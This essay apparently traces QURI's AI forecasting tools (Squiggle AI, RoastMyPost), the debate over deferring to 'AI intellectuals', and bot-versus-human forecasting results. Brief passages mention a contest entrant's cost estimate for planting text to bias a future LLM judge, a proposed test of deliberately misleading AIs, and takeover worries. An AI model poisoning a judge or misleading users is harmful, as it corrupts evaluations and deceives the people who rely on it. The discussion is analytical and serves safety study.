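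Gooen defended the criterion by arguing that a big model that only confirms what its author expected isn't very useful, and that a surprising but poor model would lose points elsewhere. The second argument depends on the judge noticing that the model is poor. In all three runs on the winning entry, Claude treated the entry's own headline figures as evidence that it was surprising. Each time, it also noted that the result depended heavily on an assumption that 15% of migrants would move to innovation hubs, yet it still gave robustness scores of 7 to 7.5. The winner had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to develop the estimate, so the same model helped to write the entry and then judged it. With eight entries and no human scores to compare, we can't tell whether that helped the entry.

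The first announced winner was kairos_. A participant then looked through the results application and found a calculation error. When QURI redid the scores, dmartin89's surprise score rose enough for dmartin89 to win. Gooen paid kairos_ $100 of his own money for second place.

The contest produced some inventive methods. One entrant had Claude propose questions in batches of 20, rejected most of them as boring or intractable, worked through the best one with OpenAI's o3-mini, and had a second copy of o3-mini criticise the result. Another estimated that it would cost $1,000 to $100,000 to plant enough text to bias a future LLM judge towards entries containing a particular phrase. QURI had threatened penalties of 10% to 40% for gaming the judge but found no reason to apply any. One participant said afterwards that they expected to make many future estimates by generating a Squiggle model with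 AI and then adjusting it.

### Competition from Claude itself

One early user had liked Squiggle but forgotten about it, and kept doing this kind of modelling in Python notebooks. They tried to use Squiggle AI to recreate risk charts that Claude had recently made for them. They eventually got most of what they wanted, but the process was slower and more frustrating than when Claude had made charts with input sliders directly. They expected Claude to get better at this within a few months, and called this "a tough race to be in".

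Gooen agreed that Claude and ChatGPT were hard to beat at many things. He thought Squiggle AI suited cost-effectiveness models that didn't need much complicated code, while elaborate custom charts were better written in JavaScript, where Claude had the advantage. He hoped users eventually wouldn't have to choose between them. Claude might call Squiggle AI whenever it needed a model, or slow tools might build large models in advance and publish the interesting results for Claude to find.

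Another commenter argued that Python notebooks using PyMC, a library for probabilistic models, could be as interactive as Squiggle and handle more advanced statistics. Gooen was wary of depending on new projects because he had seen several promising ones fade. He added that Squiggle AI, despite its name, was fairly independent of the language and could be adapted to write Python. If so, the sequence of steps and the lessons about prompting may last longer than anything specific to Squiggle.

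### How RoastMyPost checks a document

RoastMyPost users paste in a document or give its web address, choose which evaluators (automated checks) to run, and usually wait one to five minutes for comments to appear beside the text. QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost* recommends the tool for documents of 200 to about 10,000 words that make factual claims. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled nearly all the LLM work apart from web searches.

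Most evaluators split a post into chunks and check each chunk separately, in parallel where possible. In the fallacy check, a final step takes the full post and the comments from every chunk, removes some comments and writes a summary. QURI also tried agents, which choose their own next steps, and found them much slower and more expensive but only slightly better.

The fact check looks up a limited number of claims with Perplexity, and an LLM then judges them. The fallacy check compares the text with a list of common reasoning errors but doesn't search the web. The forecast check finds yes-or-no predictions with a stated percentage, rewrites each as a precise question, sends it to an LLM forecaster and flags large differences from the author's percentage. Few blog posts contain such predictions. The maths check runs simple sums through the calculator library Math.js and sends anything the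 library can't handle to an LLM. The link check uses no AI. It requests each page to see whether it exists, but many sites block these requests, and it can't tell whether the page supports the author's claim.

Chunking suits some of these jobs better than others. Suppose a post contains the sentence "Forty volunteers gave 12 hours each, or 520 hours in all." The total should be 480 regardless of context, so a check given only that chunk can catch the error. But the sentence "Most charities waste their money" doesn't show whether the author defends the claim two pages later or is about to attack it.

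### What users found

Users' reports mostly fit this pattern. One called the tool excellent at catching spelling mistakes and typos, which LLMs often miss because they infer what the writer meant. Another said it had found two real problems in their technical post, a stray "the" and a mistake about which operations in an LLM run in parallel. But the fallacy check kept flagging claims in the introduction as unjustified leaps, apparently because it hadn't taken account of the justifications in the second half.

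An author writing about farmed animals had the same trouble. The tool called a sentence in the introduction a hasty generalisation, although most of the post supported it. It called another claim unscientific, although the author had quoted it to criticise it. It also flagged a study as lacking context, while another comment confirmed that the link in the same sentence supplied it. By the author's rough count, 60% of the bad flags came from the fallacy check and 40% from the fact check. The fact check wrongly stated that there are more farmed chickens than shrimps, and Gooen thought it had confused the number killed with the number alive at one time.

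The fact check also mishandled fiction. When one author quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, it treated the scenario's invented company, OpenBrain, as something the author believed to be real. The fallacy check wrongly flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent. It doesn't search the web, so it can easily be wrong about anything newer than its training data. A philosophy blogger found that two of the broader reviews criticized hedging and "hidden assumptions" that the post discussed openly, though they were somewhat useful for predicting how readers might misunderstand it.

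At launch, QURI acknowledged a "significant" rate of false positives and advised people to use the results as prompts for human review. Gooen pointed out that the fact check had confirmed most of the claims it examined in the farmed-animal post. The post's author replied that this doesn't help much if the tool also calls some true claims false and rarely finds a real error, and almost none of the flags they opened had needed an edit. This can happen even with a check that is usually right. Suppose a post makes 100 claims, four of them false, and the check catches three of the false ones but wrongly flags one in ten of the true ones. The author then has to investigate about 13 flags to find three real errors. Spending an afternoon on this might still be worthwhile for a research group about to publish an important report, but it may not be for a blogger. The user who praised the spelling check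 said that simply prompting Claude was more useful overall.

Gooen had deliberately set the tool to show too many errors rather than too few. After the complaints he scaled back the fallacy check, but he found the tuning difficult and time-consuming. One user suggested checking possible fallacies against the whole post. The final step was already supposed to do this, but it evidently let a lot of bad comments through. Better fact-checking would need more searches, which would cost more. Gooen tried the fallacy check with Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and the results seemed a bit better but cost much more. When another user offered to pay for the best possible results, Gooen guessed that a thorough review by an agent using a top model might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words, on top of a lot of work to build the agent.

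## Is it valuable, is it safe, and who should build it

Gooen wanted tools like these to grow into systems that improve decisions by everyone from voters to governments. In his June 2024 notes, he argues that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. Someone about to start chatting with a bot could see a forecast that it would draw her into an unhealthy relationship, and decide not to start. Voters who trusted the forecasts could learn that one of two candidates was predictably terrible. Inventors could drop bad ideas early, so they would risk less by trying strange ones.

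He also expects better-informed groups to coordinate better, and so to fight fewer wars and spend less on armies. His evidence for this is thin. He cites *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker's history of the decline of violence, and concedes that the risk of conflict between large powers may have grown. Violence could also have declined for many reasons unrelated to prediction.

Lukas Finnveden made a narrower case two months later in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which lists Gooen's notes among earlier work. He argues that very few powerful people want AI to take over, so most of the risk comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. In his personal judgement, a takeover would be less than half as likely if people had reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. His argument implies that the beliefs of the people running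 AI companies and governments matter most.

### Will anyone listen?

In February 2025, Gooen himself wrote that forecasting organisations had struggled to produce estimates relevant to decisions, and that people often ignored the relevant ones. He thought the most popular intellectuals were better at marketing than at research. He expected that if someone made the best forecasting systems 50% more accurate, it would take time for many people to notice. Vaniver had raised much the same worry in 2019.

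Some readers of *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, Gooen's 2024 essay on using AI to improve how organisations are run, had seen this problem first-hand. One had spent six months on a similar system and found that executives had little interest in it as a way to align the managers below them. Another thought office politics was the obstacle, since large organisations rarely put probabilities even on statements that are easy to forecast. Gooen replied that the best-run companies are good at finding what works, and that probabilities may not help much at the top. He expected those companies to adopt AI methods if the methods were much better.

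Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, would charge thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer a question that an AI forecaster can now take on. Gooen suggested in 2024 that AI forecasts could also run inside other software, where they might settle unusual insurance claims or estimate project budgets without anyone having to read a probability. This approach suits routine decisions, but it helps much less with wars and elections, where someone still has to believe the forecast and act on it.

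### Would the developers know when to stop?

Gooen claims that the harm from altruistic work on these tools could be capped. He proposes that the developers use the tools to forecast whether further improvements would do more good than harm, and stop if the answer is ever no.

This works only if the tools are right about that question and the developers act on the answer. A good forecasting record guarantees neither. A system can be excellent at forecasting company revenue, because published figures regularly reveal its errors, and still be badly wrong about whether its own release will do net harm over twenty years. Nobody could score that forecast until it was too late to use. Developers also have jobs and years of work to protect, so they can easily dismiss an unwelcome answer by deciding that the tool isn't yet good enough to answer the question. Even if they stop, someone less scrupulous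 can continue from whatever they have published.

Gooen considered the risk that AI companies might use better forecasts mainly to build more powerful AI. He thought this unlikely to be the overall result, because the companies would have to become wiser about making AI but not about making it safe, even though safety is in their own interest. Better forecasts would also help the groups that could restrain them. But he warned that things could go very badly if AI companies used the tools much better than everyone else and still weren't persuaded to take safety seriously.

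Gooen expected governments like those of China and North Korea to do some damage by using the tools to control their populations, but guessed that improvements in Western governments would more than make up for it. Companies might exploit their customers if they can predict them better than the customers can predict themselves, so he wanted governments to intervene and the tools to be shared fairly.

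These replies assume that well-meaning users will gain at least as much as others. Finnveden notes in the Forethought essay that AI companies have privileged access to the most advanced models, which gives them a head start. Private AI forecasts are safer than prediction markets in one respect. A market on whether a politician will be assassinated could reward someone for arranging it, but asking one's own forecasting system creates no such incentive.

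### Deferring to AI intellectuals

The February 2025 essay is about "AI intellectuals", Gooen's name for software whose strategic analysis and judgement people could trust at least as much as a respected expert's. He imagines systems roughly twice as effective as the best human thinkers and safer to take advice from. He argues that switching to them would leave us strictly better off, because people already defer to human intellectuals, who have their own biases. The systems should also be at least as good as human experts at spotting dangers in later AI. He is less confident about systems a hundred times as effective, especially if they arrive quickly, and advises asking the less powerful systems what to do next.

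If advice is both better and safer, we should take it, but this argument depends on the advice being safer. It's hard to know beforehand that a system won't mislead its users when it matters most. Finnveden suggests testing this by having one team make AIs as subtly misleading as possible about events up to a year away, while researchers check whether people relying on the AIs' advice notice. If people end up believing terrible forecasts, we should assume that an AI with hidden aims could mislead them about the more distant future too.

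A LessWrong commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last thing AI needs before it can take over the world, so that working on it could bring a takeover closer. The commenter preferred more passive systems that would replace academia as the main authority on what is true.

Gooen found this picture "too clean". He expected LLMs to improve at different parts of strategy over a long period, with limited benefits from each. He guessed that a firm with a 10% better strategist might become 5% more effective per year. He also expected some AIs to be brilliant at coding or finance and foolish about much else. He did suggest, as precautions, that the systems could be slow, cost perhaps $10 an hour to talk to, and have little power to act.

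This reply is hard to reconcile with his hopes for the technology, because if better strategy changes so little, it probably won't prevent many wars. The two are compatible if strategic advice does little to help companies build AI but a lot to help people decide what to do about it. Finnveden similarly distinguishes understanding the world from building new technology. He suspects it would be good for AI to be relatively better at the first, though he isn't confident.

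A cap on harm might be more credible if someone other than the developers enforced it. In the governance essay, Gooen suggests that governments could set standards such as "99.999% resistance to bribes or manipulation", which AI companies could meet only with AI monitoring. Companies that met them could then build more dangerous systems. A commenter objected that nobody can properly inspect why a neural network produces its outputs, so a corrupt official could hide behind a "fair algorithm" and power would pass to whoever built it. Gooen answered that he wanted AI to assist human overseers, and that LLMs could write ordinary code for people to verify. His scheme depends on governments imposing such rules, which he called "perhaps very unlikely".

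Even an accurate and honest system might have little influence. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) tells a story set in 2028 in which political camps and consulting firms each have their own reasoning software. Evaluations show that one system, DR-BAYSIAN, is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few people care about its record. It wins bets at first, but then its rivals match its answers on near-term facts and limit their other claims to ones that nobody can test. Eventually most people are permanently attached to one system. The story assumes that people have broadly succeeded in making AI do what they intend.

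### Small teams and better models

Gooen thought projects in this field were most likely to fail by having no impact. If LLMs improved much faster than scaffolding, only the large AI companies' work might be useful. His example was editing a long document. In 2024, an LLM would rewrite the whole text when asked for a few changes. A small team could write software that requested only the changes and inserted them, but an AI company could make that software pointless by building the same feature into its model. He also doubted that people would build great scaffolding on their own to win less than $50,000.

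Finnveden raised a similar concern, citing the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that use more computing power. He would therefore avoid anything that industry will do better anyway. He favoured automated question writing and resolution, forecasting benchmarks, and teams inside AI companies. Gooen doesn't rank the thirteen parts of his system in his notes. He thought effective altruists might be well suited to turning their methods for breaking down problems into automated workflows, but Finnveden expected the best future systems to have no fixed series of steps.

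Metaculus's tournaments provide some evidence on this. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the other 198 questions, then combined each group's forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is

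100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots said 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots would score about −22. Zero means that the two teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these averages:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
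| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is so small that, if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Combining the forecasts of all 274 bots gave a much worse score of −12.08, so adding forecasts doesn't help if they are bad.

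Scaffolding seems to have become more useful as models improved, the opposite of what Gooen feared. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. The best of these placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Part of the drop was due to competitors using newer models. The best simple bot in spring 2026 used GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4. Still, students and hobbyists, competing for shares of a $50,000 prize pool, made seven of the top ten bots, so Gooen had underestimated what people would build for small prizes.

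The advantage may not last long. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised systems from companies like FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. A startup can stay ahead by constantly updating its product, but a nonprofit with one or two staff would struggle to. Some of these systems are also succeeding in financial markets, where a forecaster has to beat a price that already reflects other people's information. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that one founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch says it is beating the stock market.

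The best AI systems have also caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. On the platform questions, forecasters can also see the market price. One critic found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a system can do well just by staying close to it.

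Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* reports that LLMs haven't equalled its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. It also cites Metaculus professionals beating LLMs "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the September analysis of the spring tournament, found that this lead had almost disappeared.

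Gooen also predicted in 2024 that bots would gradually dominate open platforms and might scare people away, leaving "ghost towns". The first part is starting to happen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August bots held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who now works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. But people haven't left. By Metaculus's count, the Cup had 551 participants in summer 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026, while the number who answered more than three quarters of the questions stayed about the same, at 51 and 54.

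These results mostly concern ordinary questions about what will happen. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges, so Spoko's doubt about questions that compare decisions is still unresolved.

Gooen substantially revised QURI's priorities to match his move away from stored, scorable models. He now wanted the institute to develop and encourage AI systems that reason and forecast well. This made sense given how quickly LLMs were improving, but it also moved QURI closer to work that large AI companies were already doing.

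### A quiet reception

Forum readers showed more interest in QURI's tools than in the theory behind them. By June 2026, Gooen's 2024 notes had 47 points and seven comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, while Squiggle AI had 90 points and RoastMyPost had 116. On LessWrong, the notes had 11 points and no comments by April 2025, and the essay on AI intellectuals had 18 points and 11 comments. Gooen wrote that he was disappointed by the lack of attention and the downvotes, and asked whether readers disagreed with the idea or disliked the writing.

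One reader stopped at the opening summary because it sounded LLM-written, and said that such writing is almost always poor. Gooen had disclosed that he used Claude to edit the essay, and had put only the key parts back into his own voice. He found the reaction frustrating but understandable. People may likewise reject the work of AI intellectuals for its style before they consider the argument.

### The end of development at QURI

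On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI would stop developing new software and doing new research. He had felt constrained by the money available for running AI models and had become more worried that transformative AI might arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI safety, and after a lot of deliberation he decided he could do more good there. He thought he was unlikely to return to QURI full-time.

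Money had been a problem for years. In the comments, Gooen wrote that most effective altruist funders now focused on areas like technical AI safety and biological risks. The FTX Future Fund, and later a forecasting fund at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, had shown interest in work like QURI's, but both closed fairly quickly. He hadn't found an easy commercial alternative either, and he wasn't sure Squiggle offered enough to support a large company, especially as LLMs grew more powerful.

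One commenter offered to take over QURI and expand it with about $1 million over two years. Gooen was interested in what they might do with the money but saw little reason to do it inside QURI, which had a simple brand, a small community and hardly any intellectual property. He remains president of the board, and QURI has a couple of part-time contractors and no full-time staff. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online, and QURI has enough committed funding to cover basic maintenance for at least four years.
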